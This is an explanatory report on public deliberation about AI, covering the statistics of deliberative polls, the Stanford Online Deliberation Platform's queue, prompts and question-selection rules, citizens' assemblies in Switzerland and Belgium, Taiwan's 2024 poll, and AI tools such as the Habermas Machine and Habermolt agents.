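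Chang and colleagues found seven significant results in Brazil, eight in Germany, 11 in Spain and four in the United States. That total of 30 out of 144 is about four times what chance would produce. The excess is greater among the stronger results. Ten have a p-value below 0.01, where chance would produce one or two, and four are below 0.001, where chance would usually produce none. So the ratings of participants and controls clearly diverged, although regression to the mean may explain some of the divergence in Germany.

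It is harder to tell which individual effects are real, especially in the United States, which had four significant results out of 36, compared with Brazil's seven. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce four or more about one time in ten, and seven or more about one time in 500. But the tests aren't independent, because the same people rated all the proposals and many proposals were variants of each other. A quirk in one sample can produce several false alarms at once, which makes a count like the American one even less surprising.

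The same arithmetic applies to the check on prior attitudes. A fair random split would produce differences on about one to three proposals, not 13.

One strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 36 proposals, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0014. Four results certainly pass: past conversations in Brazil, national organisations in Germany, and two in Spain. The American result on past conversations has a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, so it may or may not pass.

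The effect of discussion on opinions about using past conversations without the user's knowledge was negative in all four countries. For a version in which users are informed and can read and delete their history, the effect was positive in all four. Because the four samples were independent, chance would be unlikely to produce such consistent results, so the agreement between countries is better evidence here than any single p-value.

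For the proposal that people may use chatbots to help with their relationships without telling the other person, the effect was −0.73 in Brazil and +0.45 in Germany, and both were significant. German participants' rating of the proposal fell slightly, by 0.12, and the effect was positive only because the control group's rating fell more, by 0.57.

Opinions may have changed even when a poll finds no significant effect. In the 2023 forum, an effect usually had to reach about half a point on the 0 to 10 scale to be significant. Smaller polls can detect only larger effects. For the October 2025 poll on AI regulation, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls. If the answers vary about as much as they did in 2023, an effect there would have to exceed one point to be significant. A list of significant changes from a poll of that size will therefore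 miss most moderate changes.

Chang and colleagues also argue that an unchanged rating is informative, because participants kept their view after hearing the arguments against it. This is reasonable, but the claim is about participants' final opinions, and the control group adds little to it.

### The Norwegian alternative

In the Norwegian poll, which Arnesen describes in *Enhancing public sector AI*, the team divided the 207 participants into two groups. One discussed AI in the public sector, while the control group discussed carbon capture and storage. Both groups received a briefing on their own topic and went through a full deliberative poll on the Stanford platform. The event took five hours, and everyone answered the questions about AI before and after it.

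The carbon group serves as the control for opinions on AI, and the AI group could serve as the control for opinions on carbon storage. The calculation is still a difference in differences, but its main assumption is easier to believe. Gelauff and colleagues say the advantage of the design is that everyone in both groups was willing to spend a day in an online discussion, which largely removes the gap between people who turn up and people who only fill in surveys.

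The design also accounts for changes that any deliberation might cause. Suppose a day of polite conversation with strangers makes people more trusting of public authorities, and so more willing to let them use AI. With an ordinary control group, this change would count as an effect of learning about AI. In the Norwegian design, it would occur in both groups and cancel out.

The two groups were reasonably well matched. At the start, the 118 people in the AI group knew slightly more about AI than the 89 in the carbon group, which served as the control. This was the only significant difference among the 18 measures the researchers tested, about as many as chance would produce. The AI group's average support for AI in three government tasks then rose by close to a full point on a seven-point scale, while the carbon group's changed by less than a tenth of a point. Because the control group's change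 was so small, subtracting it from the AI group's change affects this result much less than the same step affects the German ones.

The design still has weaknesses. Participants received the briefing on their own topic before the day, so someone with no interest in carbon capture could still have dropped out. Spending a day on carbon capture might also increase people's faith in technical solutions generally, including AI, and the subtraction would then hide part of the effect. The design doesn't separate the effect of talking from that of reading. It also compares only people who came, so it can't correct for differences between them and the rest of the population.

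Having the control group deliberate on a different subject also costs more, since the organisers have to run a full event for it, whereas ordinary controls need only two surveys. The extra cost matters less if they want to consult people on two subjects anyway. The November 2025 forums on AI agents and AI glasses could each have supplied the control group for the other, but the topics were so close that a weekend discussing glasses might well have changed people's views of agents.

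## How the video platform runs a discussion

Between the two surveys, participants spend most of their time in self-moderated video rooms on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform. Gelauff and colleagues, who led the platform's development, describe its rules in a chapter. The numbers below are the usual defaults, but organisers can change many of the settings, so a particular forum may have used others.

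A discussion typically lasts about an hour and covers three to six agenda items. Each item has one or more related proposals, with arguments for and against taken from the briefing materials.

### Arriving and getting a room

At first the organisers assigned people to rooms in advance and sent each person a link. They could not predict how many would turn up, which made it hard to create rooms of similar size. In March 2021 the developers introduced automatic assignment on arrival. The software picks at random from the people waiting, fills one room to its ideal size and then starts on the next. If too few people are waiting for a room of the minimum size, it holds them until more arrive.

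Random assignment gives most rooms a mix of views and keeps organisers from choosing who meets whom. But latecomers often end up together in the last rooms to open. If parents of small children or people with poor internet connections tend to arrive late, those rooms will be less varied than the others. After a cut-off time, only an organiser can place a latecomer in a room.

Participants then watch a demonstration of the buttons, sometimes after a welcome video from the organisers. Next they introduce themselves, which also lets them practise using the speaking button before the discussion begins.

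### One speaker at a time

Every microphone is off by default. A participant who wants to talk clicks "Request to Speak". If nobody else is talking, the microphone turns on and the participant's picture grows. Otherwise the participant joins a queue that everyone can see. A turn lasts up to 45 seconds, enough for about 110 words at an ordinary pace, and anyone with more to say can rejoin the queue.

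The developers also considered a weighted queue, which would have divided speaking time slightly more equally. After early tests, they chose the simple queue because participants could see how it worked. They also left out text chat to keep everyone in a single conversation without distractions.

The queue delays replies. If four people are already waiting, an answer to a remark may come three minutes later, after other speakers have changed the subject. A participant who can't wait can click "Interrupt Speaker" and talk over the current speaker for 15 seconds, while that speaker's clock stops. That is enough time to say that a claim contradicts the briefing, but hardly enough to explain why. The same person cannot interrupt again for another 15 seconds. Participants mostly interrupt to report audio problems or ask for an urgent clarification.

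A panel beside the video shows arguments for and against the current item. The organisers decide which arguments appear there and which participants see only if they click "View details". This choice deserves as much care as the wording of a proposal, since an argument that is always on screen will probably get more attention.

### Prompts for people who stay quiet

The software also sends pop-up messages, which the developers call nudges, to encourage people to speak. If nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, everyone in the room receives one. A participant who has been silent for a set time, usually 180 seconds, receives one privately. The software picks the text at random from up to 20 versions, some of which address the participant by name.

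Other versions of the message quote an argument from the briefing and invite the participant to say what they think of it. The software uses the live transcript to estimate which of the listed arguments the group has discussed least, and quotes that one. A human moderator can get a similar result by asking what opponents of a proposal would say, but the prompts can only quote arguments already in the briefing.

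*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) tested the private prompts. The platform skips some of them at random, so the researchers could compare 27,899 delivered prompts with 5,222 skipped ones. About 10 per cent of people who received a prompt asked to speak within 30 seconds, compared with about 6 per cent when the prompt was skipped, or roughly one extra request for every 24 prompts. A person's first prompt had the most effect, and by the fourth, people were no more likely to speak than without one. A language model rated the prompted contributions about as highly as the others.

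From February 2025 to February 2026, a software fault kept the speaking prompts from appearing on participants' screens. The 2025 industry-wide forum, the forum on AI glasses and Stanford's national poll on AI regulation therefore ran without one of the platform's main tools for encouraging quiet people to speak. The effect on their results was probably small, since most prompts produce no response anyway. But the platform's logs still recorded the prompts as shown, so a researcher who compared "shown" and skipped prompts from that year would wrongly conclude that the prompts had stopped working.

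### Dividing up the hour

All the rooms have to finish at the same time because they go on to a plenary session, so the software recalculates the timetable at the start of each agenda item. It takes the time left in the session, sets aside 15 minutes for writing questions, and divides the rest among the remaining items in proportion to the lengths the organisers gave them.

Suppose a room has 60 minutes and four items of equal length. Instructions take 5 minutes and question writing takes 15, which leaves 40 minutes, or 10 for each item. If the group finishes the first item after 7 minutes, 33 minutes remain, and each of the other three items gets 11.

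Any participant can propose to end an item early by clicking "Move On". The software then polls everyone privately on whether they are ready. The group moves on if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond. In a room of ten, two participants can therefore end an item if no more than one other person votes against moving on. Since October 2024, organisers have been able to choose an experimental setting that requires a larger majority early in an item.

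If nobody proposes to move on, the software prompts the group to consider it when 90 per cent of the item's time has gone and again at 100 per cent (after 9 and 10 minutes in the example). At 120 per cent, or 12 minutes, the software ends the item without a vote. The last item ends at 100 per cent instead. Whenever an item ends, people already in the queue still get their turns.

These rules keep the rooms on schedule, but a talkative group uses up time that later items need. The table gives the minutes for each item in the example, not counting the extra time for people still in the queue.

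| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ends item 1 early and then keeps to time | 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Group never votes to move on | 12 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 6.7 |

In the second case, the last proposal gets little more than half as much discussion as the first. If every room discusses the proposals in the same order, the same proposal will get less discussion in all the slow rooms.

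Even when speaking time is shared equally, each person gets little of it. Ten minutes allow at most 13 full turns, so in a room of ten most people can speak only once on each item. The 2023 chatbot forum allowed even less time, with 3.8 hours of room time for 38 proposals, or six minutes per proposal before subtracting the time for instructions and writing questions. Six minutes allow eight full turns, fewer than the number of people in many of the rooms, so most participants must have rated some proposals without having spoken about them.

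### Writing questions for the experts

After the last item, each participant can submit one question for the experts. Everyone writes at the same time, and each question appears at the side of the screen when its author submits it. When time runs out, the software submits any unfinished draft that is long enough.

Participants then rank the questions by importance, and the software combines their rankings with a Borda count. In the usual version with three questions, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. The table shows how five participants might rank three questions about chatbots.

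| Question | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Who can read my conversations? | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B. Who is liable if a chatbot's advice harms someone? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C. Why do chatbots imitate emotions? | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Question B wins, although only one person put it first, because nobody put it last. If each person had voted for a single question, A and C would have tied for first and B would have come last. The Borda count suits a group that wants questions most of its members find useful. It is less likely to choose a question that matters a great deal to one person and very little to the rest.

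Participants could try to help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, but this can backfire. If persons 1 and 2 both moved B to the bottom to help A, then C, which they like least, would win with 6 points.

The first ranking only sets the order of discussion. A group with ten questions may not reach them all in 15 minutes, so it starts with the highest-ranked one. Other participants suggest improvements to the question under discussion, its author can edit the text, and the group can vote to move on. About three minutes before the end, the participants rank the questions again to choose the first one for the experts, and then once more to choose the second. Choosing the two separately helps to avoid overlap. If the two most popular questions are both about privacy, people can choose one and then put the other lower in the final ranking.

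### Choosing which questions the experts answer

The experts have time for only a fraction of the questions from the rooms. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide*, written for a US healthcare agency's forum with human facilitators, allows 75 minutes for a plenary session. At least two experts answer each question, for about two minutes each, so there is time for fewer than 20 questions. The experts answered 11 and 9 questions at the two plenary sessions of the 2023 chatbot forum.

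In these forums a human moderator chose the questions. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) checked how well such choices represented the participants and whether software could do better. They used a test called justified representation, from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. If *n* participants propose questions and the experts can answer *k*, any group of at least *n/k* people with a shared interest deserves at least one question. With 20 participants and four questions, a group of five is large enough.

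To apply the test, the researchers had to estimate how much each participant would care about each question. They assumed that people care most about questions similar to the one they proposed. A language model converted every question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings had similar lists. A participant's score for a question was the similarity between its embedding and the embedding of the question they had proposed.

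A selection *W* fails the test if there is a large enough group *S* and a proposed question *q* such that:

*lowest score for q among members of S > highest score that any member of S gives to a question in W*

In other words, everyone in the group would be better served by *q* than any of them is by the actual selection. To measure how well or badly a selection does, De and colleagues look for the largest such group, whether or not it reaches *n/k*. They take each proposed question in turn and try each participant's best score from the selection as a threshold. They then count the people who score above the threshold for the proposed question and no higher than it for the selection. If the largest group they find has *c* members, the selection's value is:

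*α = c × k / n*

A selection passes if its value is below 1, and lower is better. Suppose there are 20 participants, the experts answer four questions, and the largest neglected group is seven people who all asked about children's safety. The value is 7 × 4 / 20 = 1.4, so the selection fails. If only three people had asked about it, the value would be 0.6 and the selection would pass.

De and colleagues audited 12 expert panels, eight from a deliberation on American electoral reform and four from Meta's forums. They compared the questions the moderator chose with random selections and with two sets produced by software. An optimisation program picked the most representative set of the participants' own questions, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote new questions to summarise them. GPT-4o did this 100 times for each panel, and the researchers recorded the average and best results.

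| Panel | Proposed | Answered | Moderator | Random (average) | Optimisation | GPT-4o (average) | GPT-4o (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 chatbot forum, panel 1 | 293 | 11 | 2.23 | 1.27 | 0.26 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| 2023 chatbot forum, panel 2 | 272 | 9 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| 2024 agents forum, panel 1 | 164 | 8 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 2024 agents forum, panel 2 | 175 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

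The moderator's selection of questions failed on six of the 12 panels, three of them narrowly, with values of 1.05 or less. The worst failure was on the first panel of the 2023 chatbot forum, where a group of about 60 people had no selected question close to theirs. A group of 27 would have been large enough to deserve one, and even a random selection would usually have done better.

The optimisation program's selections were more representative than the moderator's on all 12 panels, and so were the best of GPT-4o's 100 attempts. A single GPT-4o attempt is less reliable. On average, its selections were less representative than the moderator's on two panels, and in the 2023 forum they narrowly failed the test on both. Organisers who use a language model for this job should therefore generate many selections and audit them.

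The optimisation program's very low values are less impressive than they look, because the program searches for the selection that does best on this test. The values stayed low when the researchers repeated the audit with other embedding models. In a check on pairs of questions from the website Quora, the method scored a pair with the same meaning higher than a pair with different meanings about 87 per cent of the time. But nobody has asked participants whether the scores reflect what they wanted to know, and someone who asked about privacy may still care more about another person's question on jobs.

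The test also sets a low bar for large groups, because one well-matched question satisfies it even for a group that makes up half the participants. It covers only the questions in the pool. About 1,600 people took part in the 2023 forum, but each pool held fewer than 300 questions, so most participants had no question of their own in the audit. If one person in every room asks about access for disabled people, that question might rank low in every room. It would then be missing from the audit if the organisers pool only the top questions from each room.

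Since April 2025 the platform has offered organisers both kinds of selection. Organisers can have a list of questions ready within minutes, so participants can go straight to the plenary session. Some would leave if they had to wait. Organisers can also see which participants asked something similar to each question on the list, and mention this when they put the question to the experts. GPT-4o's questions were usually better written and more consistent in style, but choosing questions in participants' own words may build more trust.

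### Why there is no moderator

The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Online Deliberation Platform* lists an "automated moderator" among the platform's features. The moderator consists of the queue, timers, recorded instructions and prompts. The designers chose not to make it a character in the conversation that participants might address or defer to. The software also doesn't summarise the discussion or check facts.

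One reason is scale. Alice Siu, who works on the platform at Stanford, told the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that training thousands of human moderators would be too hard. But an AI persona would also solve that problem, so the designers' other reasons matter more.

The platform's moderation is modelled on the rules for human moderators at deliberative polls. These moderators should not express opinions, add information, correct false statements or ask for a show of hands, and they should intervene as little as possible. Their aim is to have participants talk to each other. Even a fair summary would signal to a group which points mattered and perhaps which side was winning. That is useful when a group has to draft a shared text, but a deliberative poll is meant to collect each member's private judgement.

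Experimental evidence suggests that moderators can sway a group when they break these rules. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013), 107 students discussed the requirements of their own course in groups of about five and then cast binding votes. The moderator stayed neutral in some groups and argued for one option in others. In the neutral groups, 17 per cent voted for one short paper and a final paper instead of three short papers. Support for this option was about 20 percentage points higher where the moderator argued for it. A second vote, on exams, showed a similar effect.

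The sample was small, and these moderators argued openly, which trained moderators at a deliberative poll would not do. Spada and Vreeland also describe a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the moderators were civil society leaders and public officials. Differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions. Identical software in every room removes this source of variation. It also protects a company's forum from suspicion. Participants would have good reason to question a summary of a discussion about Meta's chatbots if Meta's own AI model wrote it.

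The software affects the conversation, for instance by prompting everyone after 20 seconds of silence. The healthcare guide, by contrast, tells facilitators not to worry about silence, because someone will eventually talk. A pause may mean people are bored, but they may also be thinking.

### When someone says something false

Suppose a participant says that the law requires chatbot companies to delete every conversation after 30 days. Under the healthcare guide, a human facilitator must not say that this is false. But the facilitator can ask what the others think, refer them to page 10 of the briefing for more information, or suggest the point as a question for the experts. Each response casts some doubt on the claim without requiring the facilitator to take a side.

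The platform does none of this. It shows everyone the same vetted arguments but does not respond to the claim, so another participant has to challenge it. That is difficult in a discussion about AI, where a confident speaker may be the only person who seems to know the subject.

The experts can still correct the mistake before the second survey if someone doubts the claim enough to write a question about it, the people in the room choose that question, and it makes the final list. In 2023 the experts answered about one in 30 of the proposed questions. An expert might also correct the mistake while answering another question, but many false claims presumably go uncorrected.

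Automatic fact-checking would have its own risks. The transcript may be wrong, the software may misjudge a debatable claim, and people who have just been corrected publicly may stop talking. Gelauff and colleagues are cautious about any use of AI that could irreversibly affect a discussion, and they require a human to decide on most such interventions.

The in-person rules would allow a middle course. The software already matches the conversation to the listed arguments, so it could also display the relevant page of the briefing when someone makes a claim it covers. Participants might still take this as a correction if the page appeared just after someone had spoken. Showing it at the end of the agenda item would be more tactful, and everyone would still see it before rating the proposal.

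### Abuse, dropouts and technical trouble

Typically, a few administrators and helpers supervise the event from outside the rooms, using a page that lists each room's number of participants, place in the agenda, time since anyone last spoke and any warnings. Both can enter a room to watch without participants seeing them. Only administrators can speak, and they become visible when they do.

The software checks the live transcript for abuse, using a list of banned words for each language and a program that scores how toxic a remark is. Participants can also report someone for being abusive or off-topic. In either case, the software privately polls everyone in the room except the person accused and anyone who reported them. It then sends the result to the administrators, who can message the person, temporarily stop them from speaking or block them from the platform.

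This depends on an accurate transcript. In their study of speaking prompts, Gelauff and colleagues left out remarks of fewer than 100 characters, partly because short remarks are often transcribed less reliably. Insults tend to be short, so they may be transcribed wrongly. The software analyses only speech, so participants have to report offensive gestures themselves.

Participants with technical problems can press a "Help" button to reach support staff while they keep listening to the discussion. Participants without a working camera appear as a drawing. Administrators can refresh someone's browser, move people out of a room that has become too small, or restart a room from the beginning.

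Organisers can do less about people who leave or miss a session. Joining from home takes little commitment, and Gelauff and colleagues suspect that this makes attendance less predictable. Some people also have no quiet place to talk. Organisers can pay for childcare, a faster connection or a room, but they have to arrange this before the event.

Participants seem to miss a substantial part of the discussion. On average, they spent 2.0 of the 3.8 scheduled hours in the rooms in the 2023 chatbot forum, 2.0 of 3.0 in the 2024 agents forum, and 1.7 of 2.5 in the 2025 industry-wide forum. Some rooms may have finished early, and the averages don't show how many people missed a whole session. But participants only had to complete both surveys to be in the final count, so the published changes of opinion include people who heard only part of the discussion. Full attendance might have produced larger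 changes.

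## Citizens' assemblies and other formats that end in a shared text

Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, the members of a citizens' assembly write the proposals themselves and have to agree on the wording. Governments and other bodies have used the method more than 600 times, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. Groups can also draft a text together by video. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) mentions a mini-public that drafted principles for AI ethics using Zoom and Google Docs. But the two assemblies on AI described next met in person over several weekends.

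### How forty people in Switzerland wrote their proposals

In November 2025 EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each stage. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing to commit four days. The organisers then drew 40 of these volunteers at random, giving better odds to people from groups that were underrepresented among them. About 49 per cent of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 38 per cent of the final group.

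On the first day, an EPFL professor explained how AI works, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation and data security. On the second day, the participants heard more experts and then worked in small groups to name the issues that mattered most. They came up with eight clusters of issues, which they reduced to five on the third day, partly by merging some. Five groups each set objectives for one issue.

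On the last day the groups drafted proposals, some for politicians and some for society at large. All 40 members debated the drafts and voted on which to keep. They watched the wording change on a large screen, so they would notice if anyone altered it afterwards.

They adopted 20 proposals, by EPFL's count. These included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label certifying that a work is human-made.

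EPFL does not report what majority a proposal needed. Assemblies can require a simple majority, which is 21 votes with 40 members, or set a higher threshold. At 80 per cent, a proposal would need 32 votes, so nine opponents could block it. A high threshold stops a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it also encourages drafters to choose wording that nobody objects to.

One proposal was for long-term funding of AI research, with EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss open language model, as example recipients. The professor's introduction had covered Swiss initiatives. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and 57 per cent of people in the initial survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, so members may well have wanted this funding anyway. Still, the organisers would have been wiser to invite someone from elsewhere to give the introduction.

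No government had commissioned the assembly. EPFL presents the proposals as a basis for academic, institutional and political reflection, and reports no official response.

### Belgium's panel and its experts

Belgium's foreign ministry organised a panel on AI during the country's 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union. The 60 members were recruited through 16,000 invitations (Agence Europe, 2024) and met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. The organisers telephoned each member beforehand and arranged childcare and hotels. The Belgian presidency's official report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), records that all 60 turned up and only three dropped out later.

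The panel had to consider how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the event, describes the panel's output in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* as a vision of what is desirable rather than a list of recommendations. The organisers feared that detailed advice would soon be out of date.

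They also decided against an introductory presentation because they thought it would impose a framework on the discussion. Members began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications and chose their own themes. On the last weekend, experts commented on the drafts and the members finished the text. The members voted separately on whether to include each of nine messages in the report, and could explain their reasons first. All nine passed almost unanimously.

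In these messages, members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them and humans to stay involved in decisions. They also warned that monopolies give a few companies too much power, and suggested a robot tax as one way to pay for retraining.

However, Petit and Oleart (2026), who both observed the panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it served to build support for policies the EU had already chosen under the influence of large technology companies. Most of the more than 40 experts came from universities, consulting and business, and none represented trade unions or digital rights groups. The organisers were concerned about how critical members were of AI in the early sessions, so they changed which experts would speak on the last weekend to "re-balance" this.

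Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 during the panel. The official report attributes this to the "transformative nature" of citizen panels, but the change of experts may have contributed, and there was no control group to help separate the possible causes.

The claim that the results merely supported existing policy is less convincing. Press Club Brussels reported that some gap remained between the members' concerns and the EU's AI Act, particularly on deepfakes and the environment. A technology company is also unlikely to have wanted a warning about monopolies.

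Petit and Oleart are more persuasive when they say that the panel was never designed to serve a concrete policy objective. *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that the organisers presented the results to politicians, companies and a foundation on 25 May 2024. But any government can agree that AI should help people without replacing them, and then carry on as before. The Swiss proposal for a federal office is easier to follow up, because people can check in a few years whether the office exists.

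### Getting an authority to respond

In a more recent European panel, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries met over three months and delivered 23 recommendations on democracy to the European Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI was one of many topics. The Commission's response was still vague. It said the proposals would "inform" its work on democratic resilience, which does not commit it to adopting any of them or explaining why it rejects any.

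Ireland may go further, since its earlier assembly on abortion led to a referendum. An Irish parliamentary committee has twice recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, first in the report summarised in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly on AI for the United Kingdom.

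The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring citizens into the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss how to regulate the technology. It calls for local assemblies and a global deliberation to feed into the Dialogue. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026 and then published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

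The campaign's supporters include research institutes, charities and Missions Publiques, which could get work if the campaign succeeds. Petit and Oleart argue that lobbying by firms that organise mini-publics is one reason governments hold so many. The UN should therefore be careful about who advises it on the design of a citizens' track, though this isn't an argument against having one.

### Taiwan's deliberation of March 2024

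The deliberation on AI with the closest link to a government's decisions took place by video in Taiwan. It concerned how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information, including deepfakes. The Ministry of Digital Affairs called it a citizens' deliberative assembly, although it was a deliberative poll on the Stanford platform.

According to the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the assembly's organisers sent 200,000 text messages from 111, the government's official number, to random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. They selected participants from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately.

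On 23 March, 447 people took part, and 436 of them stayed throughout and completed both surveys, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024). *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, also gives the figure of 447.

The sample was unusually comfortable with technology. The organisers had wanted about 54 per cent to need a computer or the internet at work, in line with the national workforce, but 93 per cent did. Some 88 per cent had been to college or university. The weights covered only gender, age and region, so they could not correct for computer use at work or education.

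Participants spent an afternoon divided among 44 rooms, 12 of them for people in digital occupations. Before each of the two sessions, they watched a video of about four and a half minutes. The group in each room sent two questions to the plenary sessions, where eight experts answered.

Support for most of the proposals started very high and fell slightly. The table gives some of the results, not adjusted for a control group.

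| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| Government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that violate standards until they pass a review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
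| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The ministry then wrote "comprehensive recommendations" on behalf of "the citizen group", based on the ratings and discussions. Unlike the Swiss members, the Taiwanese participants had no chance to object to a sentence on the screen. The ministry didn't mention the steep drop in support for disclosing algorithms in its recommendations, although this was by far the largest change and the figure appears further down the same page.

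The ministry used some of the results directly in its work. In December 2023 it had opened a centre to evaluate AI systems, and 88 per cent of participants wanted the centre to test for information integrity. On 17 April the ministry met international AI companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models for evaluation.

The link with legislation is looser. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, later said the government "translated those ideas into law" through two acts, one on electronic signatures and one on fraud. Taipei Times (2024) reported in May that platforms could now display an advertisement only with the advertiser's electronic signature. The anti-fraud act also prohibits fraudulent advertisements on platforms and requires advertisers to disclose deepfakes of people. It took effect on 31 July, according to *The Ministry of Digital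 Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024). Tang says advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94 per cent within a year.

But according to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, the government had been working to combat fraud since July 2022. Two weeks before the deliberation, Tang was urging legislators to pass the amendments on electronic signatures, according to another report in Taipei Times (2024). None of the proposals in the deliberation's published results dealt with fraudulent advertisements or advertisers' signatures. The closest were two on labelling AI-generated content, each with at least 88 per cent support, which resemble the rule on deepfakes in advertisements. The deliberation probably gave Tang a stronger case for laws the government already wanted, and it may have influenced the deepfake rule.

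### Software that writes the shared text

Helping a group agree on a text takes skilled facilitators and a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate some of the work. Belgium's panel made a modest attempt, using software to transcribe some discussions and OpenAI's GPT-4 to summarise them. Petit and Oleart call the transcription unsuccessful. According to the official report, which is more positive, some laptop recordings were too poor to transcribe, but the results were excellent where each person had a microphone, and the summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes.

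The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes the group's statement itself. Tessler and colleagues introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The members of a small group never talk to each other. Each writes an opinion on a question, and a language model uses the opinions to write several candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the software combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms, which the system uses to produce and rank a revised set.

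To combine the rankings, the software uses the Schulze method, which can pick a winner even when majorities contradict each other. Suppose nine people rank three statements:

| Ranking, best to worst | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 |

A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, and a chain of wins is as strong as its weakest win. A beats C through B with a strength of 6 (the lower of 6 and 7), while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of 6, while B's win over A through C has a strength of 5, so A also ranks above B and wins.

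Tessler and colleagues tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants assigned to write for their group, so this doesn't show whether the system is better than a professional facilitator. Participants' views also tended to converge, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms.

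Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *HABERMOLT* that software like this can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but every participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. They also used opinions from ten online deliberations to compare ten ways of producing a consensus statement from the same opinions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the participants and how specific it was about what to do.

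Low and colleagues conclude that these two aims conflict, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline will lose some supporters. This seems plausible, and it fits the broad messages that Belgium's panel passed almost unanimously. But their own evidence is mixed. When they told a language model to be specific, one judge preferred its statement to an ordinary AI summary in only 26 per cent of clear-cut comparisons, while the other preferred it in 87 per cent. The second judge's preferences suggest that specific wording loses very little support. No human participants rated the statements, so it is hard to know which judge was right.

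### Agents that deliberate for people

The deliberations in that comparison came from Habermolt, a public website where the participants are AI agents acting for human users. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a memory file. At intervals the user chooses, it checks the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then determines the winning statement from the agents' rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions.

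By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. The agents' opinions were very similar. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.75 when agents wrote from memory and 0.65 when they first interviewed the user on the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The most likely explanation is that much of what the agents wrote came from the language model rather than the user.

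Users rarely checked what their agents submitted. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. The rankings contain even less human input. When someone adds a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agent submits a new one, which no agent ever did.

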